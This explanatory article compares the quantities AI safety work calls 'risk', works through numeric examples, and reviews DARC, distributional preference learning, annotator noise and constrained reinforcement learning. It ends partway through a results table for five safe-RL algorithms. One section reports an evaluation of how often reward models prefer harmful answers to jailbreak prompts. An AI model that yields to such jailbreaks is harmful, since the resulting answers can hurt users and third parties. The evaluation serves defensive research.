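# What "risk" means in different AI safety methods, and when reducing one kind raises another

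## Five quantities called risk

AI safety researchers try to prevent harms that range from a chatbot's bad answer to a robot running into an obstacle to the deaths of millions of people. Researchers in every part of the field say they want to reduce risk, but they use the word for at least five different quantities: the spread in people's ratings of a response, the breach of a limit on cost, the loss on the worst input anyone could supply, the average of the worst outcomes, and the probability of a catastrophe. A method that lowers one of these can leave another unchanged or raise it.

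The ambiguity is older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), economists sometimes mean variability, while safety engineers mean the chance of an event together with its consequences. The machine learning usage comes from statistics. In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) trace it to Abraham Wald, who in 1939 attached a numerical loss to each kind of statistical error and called the expected loss "risk". In machine learning textbooks, minimising risk therefore usually means making the average loss small, with no special attention to the bad cases.

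Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions or outputs. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so the same policy can behave differently on two runs of the same task.

A language model's action is a piece of text, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore ask people to rate or compare responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing among candidate responses, criticises such training for treating human preferences as noisy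 readings of a single underlying score. In effect, the training averages over people who want different things, which is already one way of handling risk.

### Three choices behind a risk measure

A loss, or cost, is a number for how bad an outcome is, with higher numbers being worse. A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, treats this as the basic step in any decision under uncertainty, since nobody can minimise a distribution directly. Before taking that step, we have to choose what to count as loss and what the loss varies over.

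Researchers measure very different things. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure a cost that rises with each time step a simulated robot spends violating a safety rule, such as a speed limit. Zou and colleagues measure satisfaction on a rating scale. For an image classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, measures the magnitude of harm over a set period.

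These quantities also differ in their source of variation, which is easier to overlook. In the human evaluation that Zou and colleagues ran, the risk column gives the standard deviation across raters who scored the same response. Another column in the same table gives the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, where the variation is across prompts. A user might care about both, but neither determines the other, since raters can disagree about a response with a good average score and agree about a bad one. For the robots, the variation is across episodes, which are complete runs of a task. The starting layout, the policy's random choices and the environment's response can all change between episodes. For human extinction, the variation is across possible futures, only one of which will happen.

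*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) averages over a more unusual source of variation, the designer's uncertainty about their own preferences. It assumes that a person with enough time could write those preferences down as a program, but doesn't know before starting which program it would be. Even if two papers use the same formula for risk, their results aren't comparable if one averages over raters and the other over the programs a designer might have written.

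### The five measures and the exponential value

Rater disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of different people's ratings of the same response. For n ratings r₁, …, rₙ with average r̄, the sample variance is

Var = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

and the standard deviation is its square root. Adding two points to every rating changes neither number. A response that every rater finds equally terrible has a disagreement of zero, which is why anyone who minimises disagreement has to keep an eye on the average as well.

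A cost budget is a limit d that a safe reinforcement learning method places on cost, usually on its average. With C for the total cost of an episode, the requirement is

E[C] ≤ d

where E means the expected value, or average. A constraint violation on average means E[C] > d. A constraint violation in a single episode means C > d in that episode, and a policy that never commits the first kind can commit the second kind often. Tetteh and Fleming, whose budget is 25, chose to measure the costliest episodes separately for this reason. Rockafellar is blunt about average constraints where the safety of a structure or the avoidance of bankruptcy is at stake: "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" He accepts averages for long-running operations in which good and bad results can safely cancel out.

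Worst-case loss is the largest loss over a stated set S of inputs that an adversary may choose from:

max L(x), over all x in S

The formula uses no probabilities, which is a large advantage because they are often the hardest thing to obtain. But one extreme input determines the whole number, however unlikely that input is, and a designer may find that no system meets the requirement. The number is also meaningless until someone specifies what is in S, and in some problems it is meaningless even then. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing the value of a normally distributed variable, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The variable has no upper limit, so every guess has an infinite worst-case penalty, and a sensible guess scores no better than an absurd one.

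Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Write q(u) for the loss that a share u of outcomes do not exceed. Then

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

In practice an evaluator sorts 100 episodes by cost and averages the ten costliest. CVaR came out of finance, as a repair to an older measure called value at risk, which reports only the loss at the edge of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second formula that gives the same number:

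CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] }

Here t is a trial value for the edge of the tail, and the second term charges for every loss beyond it. The discovery made CVaR practical as a training target, because an optimiser can adjust t and the system together and need not work out first where the tail begins. (Their paper labels the measure by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their 0.90 corresponds to α = 0.1.)

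The probability of catastrophe is the chance that harm passes a stated threshold T of extreme severity:

P(L > T)

This quantity depends heavily on T, which writers set at very different levels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million fatalities, or severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at about 10% of the world's population affected, which is more than 800 million people. Rockafellar complains that a limit of this type doesn't measure how far beyond the threshold the bad outcomes lie, so it can't distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster. That complaint applies to any choice of T.

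Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an AI's performance with two reference values. The baseline value is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is how well they go if the course of events has nothing to do with human preferences, as though people had never improved anything. A robot that knocks over a vase lands slightly below the baseline. Performance becomes catastrophic as it approaches the orthogonal value, with the AI undoing what people had built up. This definition doesn't depend on a fixed number of deaths. It also differs from the worst case, which in their usage is what a capable and malicious AI would bring about, because most writers on misalignment fear an AI that destroys things as a by-product of some other goal. Performance is an expected value in their framework, so this measures how bad things are on average rather than the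 probability P(L > T).

A sixth formula, the exponential value, turns up both in the alignment of chatbots and in arguments about what an AI should be willing to gamble. It is a risk-averse average of a benefit R:

V = −(1/β) × log E[exp(−βR)]

The exponential makes low values of R weigh heavily in the average, and the logarithm returns the result to the original units. When β is close to zero, V is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, V falls towards the worst outcome with nonzero probability. Zou and colleagues use a known equivalence to interpret V in a second way. In this interpretation, an opponent can change the probabilities of the outcomes to lower the average, but each departure from the true probabilities adds a penalty. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.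 V is the lowest sum of average and penalty that the opponent can reach. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so the opponent can lower the average further.

### Four systems and one hundred cases

Suppose four systems each face the same 100 equally likely cases. System A loses 30 every time. System B loses nothing in 99 cases and 500 in one. System C loses 10 in 99 cases and 120 in one. System D loses nothing in 50 cases and 28 in the other 50. Let the cost budget be 25 and the catastrophe threshold 400.

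| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 30 | 5 | 11.1 | 14 |
| Within the mean budget of 25? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of single cases above 25 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Variance | 0 | 2,475 | 119.8 | 196 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 49.7 | 10.9 | 14 |
| CVaR at 10% | 30 | 50 | 21 | 28 |
| Largest loss | 30 | 500 | 120 | 28 |
| Probability of passing 400 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

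Each of the four systems is the safest by some measure. A has zero variance, but it is the only system whose mean loss exceeds the budget of 25. B has the lowest mean by a wide margin and is the only system that would meet a budget of 10, but it is also the only one that can lose 500. C has the lowest CVaR, since its ten worst cases are one loss of 120 and nine of 10, which average 21. D has the lowest maximum loss and meets the budget on average, but it loses more than 25 in half of all cases.

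D does better than A in every one of the 100 cases, since D never loses more than 28 and A always loses 30. Variance still ranks A as less risky, and adding the mean does not necessarily fix this. A common compromise is the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of two, A scores 30 and D scores 14 + 28 = 42, so D still ranks as riskier. In finance, a coherent risk measure must satisfy four conditions, which Kisiala (2015) sets out in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*. One of them, monotonicity, rules out ranking D as riskier than A. CVaR is coherent, but the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not. Zou and colleagues, who report a score of that type for chatbot responses, state that they do not claim coherence for variance.

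A measure's settings matter as much as the choice of measure. If CVaR covers the worst 5% of cases instead of the worst 10%, C's value rises to 32 while D's stays at 28, so D becomes the safest. If it covers the worst half, B is the safest, with an average loss of 10. The catastrophe threshold also affects the comparison. At 400, only B can cause a catastrophe. At 100, B and C each have a 1% probability of causing one, but that figure doesn't reflect that B's loss is more than four times C's. Value at risk is even less informative about B. At the 10% level it is zero, because B's one bad case lies beyond the cutoff.

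The exponential value alone can reproduce several of these conclusions. The next table defines benefit as negative loss and reverses the sign of the result so that lower is again better.

| β | A | B | C | D | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 | B, C, D, A |
| 0.01 | 30 | 90.6 | 12.0 | 15.0 | C, D, A, B |
| 0.1 | 30 | 453.9 | 74.0 | 21.7 | D, A, C, B |

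When β is 0.001, the four systems rank in the same order as they do by mean. At 0.01 the ranking matches the one by CVaR at 10%, and at 0.1 it matches the one by largest loss. These matches would not hold for every set of systems. But β is still hard to treat as a technical detail to tune at the end, because its value determines which system is selected.

### When the measures agree

In an important class of cases, the five measures rank systems in the same order. Suppose several systems have the same mean loss m, and their losses differ only in scale. Each loss can then be written as L = m + s × Z, where Z is the same random variable for every system, with mean zero, and s is a positive scale factor. Doubling s doubles the standard deviation, the distance from the mean to the CVaR, and the distance from the mean to the largest loss, if there is one. As s grows, the probability of passing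 any threshold above the mean cannot fall, and the exponential value of the corresponding benefit cannot rise. Apart from ties, every measure therefore ranks the systems by s, and it hardly matters which one a researcher reports.

Normal distributions, or bell curves, are the standard example. For a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CVaR is μ + kσ, where k depends only on α. *Incorporating Black-Litterman Views in Portfolio Construction* (2017) gives k as the height of the standard normal curve at the edge of the tail, divided by α, which is about 1.755 for α = 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev used a formula of this kind to prove that minimising variance, value at risk or CVaR leads to the same portfolio, provided that losses are normal, the tail covers no more than half the distribution, and the investor's required return is binding. The last condition holds the means equal.

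They tested their method on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares, whose returns they modelled as normally distributed. The minimum-variance portfolio had a mean monthly return of 1.1% and a standard deviation of about 6.2%. By the formula, its average loss in the worst tenth of months is about 9.7%, and a portfolio with the same mean can have a smaller average loss only if its variance is lower.

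When losses are skewed, standard deviation and CVaR can rank two systems differently even if their mean losses are equal. Suppose D loses 0 or 28 with equal chance, while a system E loses 12 in 90% of cases and 32 in the other 10%. Both have a mean loss of 14. E's standard deviation is 6, less than half of D's, but its CVaR at 10% is 32, against 28 for D. Half of D's variance comes from the cases in which it loses nothing, because variance includes deviations below the mean as well as above it.

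Variance and CVaR can both favor a system with a rare, extreme loss. Suppose a system F loses 13 in 99 cases out of 100 and 113 in the other, again with a mean of 14. F has a lower standard deviation than D (about 9.9 against 14) and a lower CVaR at 10% (23 against 28). But someone worried about catastrophe would ask about the largest loss, which is about four times as high for F, and about the chance of losing more than 100, which only F can do. Kisiala reports a milder case from finance. In his numerical examples, the minimum-variance and minimum-CVaR portfolios coincide when losses are normal, and the CVaR portfolio is less risky when they are not.

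*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that the AI losses that matter for alignment are far from normally distributed, and describes them as fat-tailed, sparsely sampled and partly adversarial. If that is right, the measures stop agreeing in the part of the field where the stakes are highest.

The table of four systems lists every case, but someone testing system B would see only a sample. If the tester draws 100 cases at random, the chance of never seeing the loss of 500 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. B's measured mean, variance, CVaR and maximum would then all be zero, and B would look like the safest of the four systems on every row. A test of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million cases.

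The table also simplifies the literature in another way. All four systems lose the same unit over the same 100 cases, so the only choice left is the rule that produces the final number. Studies that report a reduction in risk usually differ in the unit, the cases and the rule. The spread in ratings of a chatbot's answers, the number of time steps in which a robot breaks a rule, and the probability of several million deaths have no common unit and no common source of chance. To tell whether reducing one raised another, someone has to measure both on the same system.

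## Choosing the answer that raters disagree about least

DARC, the method Zou and colleagues proposed for choosing among candidate responses, is a useful first case because its human evaluation reports both rater disagreement and CVaR for the same answers. The language model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, as in the common best-of-K procedure. DARC changes only the rule for choosing which one the user sees, so the model isn't retrained.

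Best-of-K returns the candidate with the highest average score, but people can still disagree about that candidate. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether the ATF, the US agency that enforces federal firearms law, is a violation against the American people. Best-of-K returned an essay arguing that the agency erodes citizens' freedoms. Five people rated it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. DARC returned a drier account of what the agency does and what the Supreme Court has held, and its ratings were 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The average rose from 5.0 to 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6, but the five ratings total 36), and the standard deviation fell from 2.92 to 0.84.

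### How the rule works

The procedure has four steps.

1. The language model writes a fixed set of candidates, 16 per prompt in the automated tests.
2. Each candidate receives several scores, either from different people or from a reward model that reads several rewordings of it.
3. For each candidate, DARC computes the average score, the spread, and the exponential value V, with β = 1 by default. The average minus V is the "risk premium", the amount that the rule deducts for disagreement.
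4. DARC picks a candidate by one of several rules.

Plain DARC takes the candidate with the highest V. The variant DARC-τ first discards every candidate whose risk premium exceeds a cap τ, unless that would leave none. Another version subtracts a multiple of the premium from V. DARC-ε keeps every candidate whose V is within a tolerance ε (0.25 by default) of the highest, then returns the one with the smallest standard deviation.

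For the ATF essay, V is about 2.54 and the premium 2.46. For the drier answer, V is about 6.91 and the premium only 0.29. V can be so far below the average because it is also a worst case against an opponent who pays to change the probabilities. Here the outcomes are raters, so the opponent is changing the make-up of the audience. With n raters who gave scores Rᵢ, the opponent chooses weights qᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

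Σ qᵢRᵢ + (1/β) × Σ qᵢ log(n × qᵢ)

The first sum is the average rating in the new audience, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real audience. Setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to exp(−βRᵢ). At β = 1, each extra point of satisfaction divides a rater's weight by about 2.7.

The person who gave the essay a 1 goes from 20% of the audience to 93%. The average rating in that reweighted audience is 1.24 and the penalty is 1.30, which add up to V. The essay's DARC score therefore depends almost entirely on its lowest rating. That is very pessimistic for a default setting on a ten-point scale, although a smaller β would make it less so.

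Zou and colleagues give a second reason to avoid disagreement. A small panel gives only a rough estimate of an answer's true average score, and more disagreement makes it rougher. With five raters, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the essay and 0.4 for the drier answer, so someone who wants only a high average should be more wary of the essay's score. This reason weakens as the panel grows, since a thousand raters would give a precise estimate of the average for even a very divisive answer. The first reason, sparing people a bad answer, does not weaken in the same way. A developer who penalises spread should know which reason applies, because the two call for different penalties.

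### What people thought of the answers

The human evaluation used 500 prompts and five raters per answer. These are the results for the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement.

| Method | Average rating | Rater disagreement (standard deviation) | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DeAL | 7.99 | 1.13 | 7.33 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-τ | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
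| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The numbers are ratings, not losses, so a higher CVaR is better. The evaluators averaged each answer's ratings and then computed CVaR across prompts, so the worst tenth here is ten prompts. DARC-ε beats best-of-K in every column, so on these prompts it had both less disagreement and a better tail.

DeAL shows that lower disagreement and a better tail don't always go together. It steers the language model as it writes by trying several possible next tokens (words or parts of words), extending each a little way and using a reward model to pick the best continuation. DeAL's answers divided raters more than those of any other method in the evaluation, yet its tail is 1.23 points better than best-of-K's. Its tail is also better than those of four other baselines whose disagreement is between 0.81 and 0.87.

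These results are compatible because the evaluators average each answer's ratings before calculating CVaR, which hides disagreement between raters. An answer rated 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 enters the calculation as an 8. DeAL could improve the weakest answers for most people while leaving a minority unimpressed, and CVaR over prompts would reflect only the improvement. Someone worried about being in that minority would want the average of the worst tenth of individual ratings, which neither column gives. DARC and DARC-τ also rank in the opposite order in the two columns, but a gap of 0.08 over ten prompts is weak evidence of a real difference.

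The paper also combines the first two columns into one score, the average minus about twice the spread. For these prompts, the printed scores for DARC and DARC-ε are 0.3 higher than the formula gives, so the separate columns are more reliable evidence.

It's odd that the average rose. If answers were selected by their true average ratings, best-of-K would achieve the highest average by definition, and a cautious rule could at most equal it. Yet DARC-ε beat it by 0.72. The answers were probably chosen using a reward model's scores, since the paper reports identical human scores, over all 500 prompts, for DARC-ε run on such scores. For the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on the test set MT-Bench, DARC-ε lowered the average reward from 4.53 to 4.46. So people liked the answers more while the reward model scored them slightly lower, which suggests that best-of-K was picking answers that the reward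 model overrated. In that case, much of DARC's benefit is protection against the reward model's errors, and that benefit would shrink with a more accurate model.

The gain over best-of-K also grows with disagreement, from 0.13 points in the fifth of prompts where raters agreed most to 1.04 points in the fifth where they agreed least. The trend makes sense, but the analysis exaggerates it because it groups prompts by how much raters disagreed about best-of-K's answer. Some prompts are in the last group because of one stray low rating, which also lowers the answer's average and makes almost any replacement look better.

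### Rewording as a stand-in for people

Hiring five raters for each of 16 candidates on every prompt is too expensive. A cheaper version of DARC has a language model reword each candidate without changing its facts, then has a reward model score every version. It uses the standard deviation of those scores as a proxy for human disagreement, which adds only about 2% to the running time. The paper labels this number "risk" in its automated results, but it measures how much a reward model's score depends on wording.

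The stand-in partly tracks human disagreement. Their rank correlation is 0.65, which falls to 0.41 after adjusting for average reward and answer length. Of the 100 prompts the stand-in ranks as most contentious, 64 are also among the 100 that people disagree about most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

The spread of the reward model's scores across rewordings of an answer sometimes differs greatly from how much people disagree about that answer. When the question was what position you are in if you overtake the runner in second place, all raters gave the correct answer the same score, but the reward model's scores for its rewordings had a standard deviation of 3.2. In another case, the answer to a probability question broke off before the final number. The reward model gave every rewording the same score, but people disagreed sharply, with a standard deviation of 1.64. Zou and colleagues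 therefore call this spread a screening signal and not a calibrated estimate of human disagreement.

A test on the larger model Qwen2.5-14B shows that the source of variation matters. One baseline chose the answer with the best CVaR over rewordings. This raised the CVaR over prompts only from 5.11 to 5.16, while plain DARC raised it to 5.38 with a higher average reward. The two CVaRs use the same formula but measure different kinds of variation. The CVaR over rewordings is also very crude, since the worst tenth of eight or nine scores is just the lowest score.

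### An answer that nobody prefers

Suppose four raters score two answers. The first answer gets 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the second gets 5, 5, 5 and 10. Three raters are indifferent and the fourth much prefers the second answer, so nobody prefers the first. If we rank the answers by their average minus one sample standard deviation, the first gets 5. The second has an average of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so it gets 3.75 and ranks below the first.

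Zou and colleagues use this formula as a substitute for V that takes less compute. They prove that it can also be a worst case over nearby audiences, with distance measured by the χ² divergence, if the penalty is small enough. In the example, the penalty is too large. The formula gives the second answer 3.75, but no audience made up of these four people could give it an average below 5, because nobody rated it lower than that. To reach 3.75, the opponent would have to give the enthusiast a weight of minus 25% and the other three raters a combined weight of 125%. The paper treats this case as harmless because the formula then underestimates the true worst case, which errs on the side of caution. But it underestimates some candidates more than others, which can reverse their order, as it does here.

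V avoids the mistake. At β = 1, V is about 5.29 for the second answer and 5 for the first, and raising someone's rating never lowers V. However, the extra controls can reintroduce the mistake. The second answer has a risk premium of 0.96, so any cap below that discards it and the first answer wins. A tie-break on spread with a tolerance of 0.3 also selects the first answer, because the two values of V differ by only 0.29 and the first answer has no spread.

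The default tolerance of 0.25 is just small enough to prevent this with four raters, but not with five. If the ratings are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, V is about 5.22, so an answer that all five raters give a 5 is within the tolerance. However high the fifth rating is, it can raise V by at most log(5/4), about 0.22, when the other four are 5. The paper proves that no candidate beats DARC-ε's choice on both V and spread, but these only summarize the ratings, so DARC-ε can still choose an answer that no rater prefers.

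DARC-ε probably did best with real people because of where their ratings fall on the scale. When answers average about 8 out of 10, a rating can be at most two points above the average but as many as eight below it. Most of the spread then has to come from unhappy raters, so a rule that avoids spread will mostly avoid answers that some raters dislike. On a task where typical answers are mediocre and a few people occasionally love one, the same rule would remove the answers they love.

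### An earlier method, and fewer jailbreaks

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treated an answer's score as a distribution before DARC did. The paper starts from hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in, and which instructions they received. An ordinary reward model merges all of this into one number. The paper's model instead predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, either a normal distribution with its own mean and variance or, in the categorical variant, a set of probabilities over evenly spaced scores. It is trained on ordinary comparisons, by making the observed choices as likely as possible under the predicted distributions.

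They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model is not given the question each rater was answering. To see whether this matters, they took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. An ordinary reward model did so in 52.4% of cases when trained only on helpfulness, 3.7% when trained only on harmlessness, and 25.1% when trained on both. But on innocent prompts, the model trained only on harmlessness picked the more helpful answer about half the time, which is no better than chance.

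The distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary combined model when they ranked answers by predicted mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
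| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the categorical variant, risk aversion removed more than half of the bad preferences without reducing helpfulness. The rate of bad preferences was 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, which a developer would otherwise use. Disagreement and harm fell together because the disagreement was between people judging helpfulness and people judging harm. Instructions for cutting down a stop sign score well with the first group and badly with the second, so the predicted distribution is wide and its lower end is poor. A polite refusal has a narrower distribution.

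The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so the mean-and-variance variant uses the same kind of formula that rejected 5, 5, 5, 10. It helped here because the harmful answers had the widest distributions. The experiment also measured only which answer each reward model would favour, and did not include training a chatbot on the result.

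### Whose disagreement it is

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with an imagined company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits most users a little, but poorer students lose information they need in order to pay for college.

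The cause is how reward models learn from comparisons. The paper proves that the standard method ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, a voting rule called the Borda count. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so a large group with a slight preference can outvote a small group with an urgent need. It also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it collects.

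Whether a rule that avoids disagreement would help depends on what the poorer students know. Suppose one rater in five comes from a low-income family. The answer that mentions the grant gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and the answer that leaves it out gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3. Four of the five raters prefer the second answer. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1.79, so spread can't distinguish the two answers, even though the low-income rater strongly prefers the first. V can, because it gives extra weight to low ratings. At β = 1, V is 6.22 for the answer with the grant and 4.54 for the one without, and plain DARC chooses the answer with the grant.

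But low disagreement is reassuring only when the people who stand to lose are on the panel and can tell what they are losing. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't miss it, and might give the second answer a 7 like everyone else. The spread is then zero, and every rule in this section picks the answer that leaves the grant out. A small panel might also include nobody who stands to lose. If a fifth of users have low incomes, a random panel of five will include none of them about a third of the time.

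Replacing a divisive answer also leaves the people who liked it with one they like less. In the ATF example, the first rater gave the argumentative essay a 9 and its replacement a 7. That seems fair when another rater's score rises from 1 to 8, but a chatbot that applies the rule to every contested question will drift towards an institutional tone, and the same readers will be less satisfied each time.

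In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what is left out whenever a single answer is chosen. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of 20 Malaysian participants judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three accepted an answer other than the winner. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which may be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

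The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. So the figure mostly reflects that people found most answers acceptable, and the case for cultural viewpoints depends on the written reasons participants gave. When several answers are acceptable, DARC can choose the least divisive one with little loss to most users, but a system that makes the same choice every time will never show anyone the alternatives.

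### Disagreement or noise

All of this assumes that a rating expresses an opinion, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often doesn't. They searched two datasets of human feedback for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot says hello back, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 for harm, and a reworded version as 0. On pairs of harm prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

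The researchers sort responses into four types. In the first, people have no opinion and give a number because the task requires one. In the second, they form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The third is measurement error, as when an annotator misreads the task, and the fourth is genuine preference. Of 44 cases in which someone changed their score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points, the researchers put 25 in the first type and only one in the fourth. They classified the cases by hand, partly from the content of the exchange, so the exact split is less reliable than the evidence that scores changed.

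Discarding the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher, so the inconsistency did not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive. Part of this link may come from the rating scale itself, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points and will look both strict and consistent.

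These findings matter for DARC because the spread of five ratings combines differences between people with instability in each person's own ratings. If most of the spread is instability, penalising it doesn't protect any particular person. It may still improve the estimate of the average, which was the second reason for the penalty, but having so few ratings limits that benefit. If ratings are roughly normal, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third, so a tie-break on spread will sometimes favour a candidate whose raters agreed by chance.

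More raters would reduce the effect of chance but would not separate the two sources of spread. Separating them requires some raters to rate the same answers twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small set of repeated items would be informative. Filtering is a cruder remedy, and they leave open whether a reward model trained on filtered ratings would be better.

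## Cost budgets for simulated robots

Unlike DARC, safe reinforcement learning builds its limit on risk into training, so the policy itself changes. Most experiments in this field use simulated robots. Violations are easier to measure in simulated robots than in chatbots because the simulator counts each one exactly, while it can be unclear whether a chatbot rating reflects an opinion or noise.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step the robot observes its surroundings and acts, then receives a reward and a cost. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the return R and the costs add up to C. The problem is to find the policy that achieves

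maximum E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this framework as the standard for the field. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but nobody can tell before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer states the requirement directly. Ray and colleagues also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. They set the budget at 25 for episodes of 1,000 time steps, with a cost of 1 for each step in violation, so a robot may break the rules for up to 2.5% of its time on average. Later studies have often kept the budget of 25, although designers can change it.

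### How the multiplier works

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on cost. With λ as the price, or multiplier, the policy maximises

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

and the training procedure adjusts λ as it goes.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record the returns and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase return minus λ times cost. Many versions train two networks to help with this, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward critic and a cost critic. They predict how much reward and cost lie ahead.
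3. Compare the batch's average cost with the budget, and change λ by a small multiple η of the difference: λ becomes λ + η × (average cost − d), or zero if that is negative.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new λ.

The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, because the multiplier adjusts as the average cost changes. Suppose η is 0.01 and the average cost is 45. The multiplier rises by 0.2, which makes a shortcut through a forbidden area less worthwhile. If the average later falls to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1 and the robot can take slightly more risk.

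This procedure uses only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, the same as that of a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode. Both produce the same change in λ, although CVaR at 10% is 100 for the first and 10 for the second. If their returns are equal, the formula in step 2 also gives them the same score whatever λ is, because a cost of 100 in one episode counts as much as a cost of 10 in each of ten episodes.

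The mean cost does put some limit on the tail. Costs can't be negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, and CVaR at 10% is never more than ten times the mean. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 can therefore have a CVaR anywhere from 25 to 250. A crude way to keep the CVaR below 25 is to keep the mean below 2.5, which requires no tail statistics during training.

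### Five algorithms on one task

Tetteh and Fleming measured both quantities for five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark with many of the same robots and tasks. They kept the budget of 25, tested each trained policy on 100 new episodes, and called a policy tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of 25 or less. In the task PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a series of goals across a floor marked with circular hazards. The hazards have no physical barrier, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends inside one. Each test episode has a new layout.

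| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

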